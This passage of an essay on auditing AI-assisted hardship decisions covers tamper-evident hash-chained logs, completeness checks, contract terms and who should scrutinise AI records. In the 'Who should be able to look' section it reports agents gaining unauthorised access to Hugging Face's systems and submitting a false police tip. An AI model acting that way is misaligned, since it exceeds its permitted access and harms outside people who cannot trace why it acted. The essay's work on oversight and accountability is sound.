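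People also need some assurance that nobody has altered the record. The usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an early entry breaks every later link. *Securing and Auditing* cites measurements of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At twenty events per case, a thousand applications would need about 10 megabytes, not counting the documents and messages, so neither processing time nor storage is a serious objection to this part of the record.

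Whoever controls the whole chain could still rewrite it from the beginning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) addresses this by regularly posting a fingerprint of the log to a blockchain, a public ledger that the operator can't edit. It notes that ordinary monitoring tools are designed for a cooperative operator, but someone challenging a decision can't assume they have one. The council could more simply send a fingerprint to an ombudsman every week.

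A perfect chain may also be incomplete. If the supplier ran Ms A's panel four times and logged only the last run, every link would still be valid. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat completeness as a separate question and test it against a record that the agent does not write. Here, the model developer's bills would work well, because they would show requests from all four runs. The council could also compare its list of applications with the supplier's list of decisions.

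The law does not yet secure all of this. The EU's logging duties for systems like this one start in December 2027. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. Until that changes, the contract matters most. It should entitle the council to a copy of the record for every case, set a retention period longer than the appeal period, require notice before the supplier changes the model, fix a price for replay tests and give auditors direct access to the supplier.

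The council also needs a reason to enforce these terms. Under the scheme Zhao and colleagues propose, a missing record makes a claim undecidable, and in practice an undecidable complaint usually fails. Ms A would then lose because the council or its supplier had kept poor records. Under a fairer rule, a missing record would be grounds for a new decision by an officer.

### Who should be able to look

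*Suspicious Minds*, an essay by Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) for the legal site Lawfare, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make systems more capable by making them harder to scrutinise. The essay opens with a series of incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. People outside these companies bore the consequences and had no records of their own that could show why the agents had acted this way.

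The argument builds on a broader proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) that developers design agents to obey the law, because agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Many legal rules depend on why someone acted. A council may refuse Ms A because of her income but not because of her ethnicity, so anyone enforcing the rule needs some way to tell which reason the council acted on.

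This is a convincing case for making AI systems open to scrutiny, but it doesn't settle who should scrutinise them. People can find some serious faults without understanding the model, as the vote count in Ms A's case shows, and a replay test needs only the panel's inputs and outputs. Such checks may become more important. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, and warns that some of the most useful techniques for this could degrade as AI develops. A right to findings, votes and replay tests would probably stay useful for longer than a right to written reasoning alone, which could lose much of its value.

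Some of the record is better suited to an expert body than to an applicant. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that when developers show people only a cleaned-up summary of a model's private reasoning, they are deciding whether outside auditors can evaluate it. An auditor bound by confidentiality could read that reasoning, the supplier's prompts and other applicants' files without raising most of the confidentiality objections to giving them to Ms A. A regulator can also demand records from the supplier, and a court can compel disclosure and overturn the refusal. But a court acts only when somebody brings a case, and that person usually needs evidence first.

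One objection to audit by others is that it takes away Ms A's own standing. If a regulator certifies that the panel works well, the council might answer her complaint by sending her the certificate. She would then be the subject of an inquiry between two institutions, which is close to what Mashaw objected to. She would also be relying on the auditor to do its job well.

Just Security's *The Double Black Box* describes weaknesses in the oversight of American national security decisions, which the public can't see and Congress and the courts have to check on its behalf. Congress sometimes works hard, but thin staffing, limited expertise and politics get in the way, and the courts largely defer to the executive. A hardship scheme isn't secret in that way, so journalists and advisers can do more to check it. Still, an ombudsman with four staff and two hundred councils to supervise could end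 up relying on the suppliers' own reports.

Sampling also supports the objection, because an auditor who reads 60 of 1,000 refusals has a 6 per cent chance of reading Ms A's. The audit may improve the scheme later, but it does nothing about the decisions the other 940 people received. Ms A also knows things that an auditor doesn't, such as when her former employer should have paid her, and she has a stronger motive to check the record.

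However, giving the record only to individuals would make discrimination almost impossible to detect, and it would favour people with time, confidence and education. A welfare adviser can partly make up for this. An adviser who has seen the findings in thirty clients' cases might notice that the panel counted back pay as income in half of them and ignored it in the rest. That would be enough to show that the council has no consistent rule, even though the thirty clients aren't a random sample.

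An institutional audit need not exclude Ms A if she can start it. The council could give her the findings and votes automatically, and let her or her adviser put specific questions to the auditor, such as whether the panel ran more than once or whether a different surname would have changed the result. The auditor would examine the parts of the record she can't see and send her an answer about her own case, with reasons. She could cite that answer in her request for a review, and the review officer would have to respond to it.
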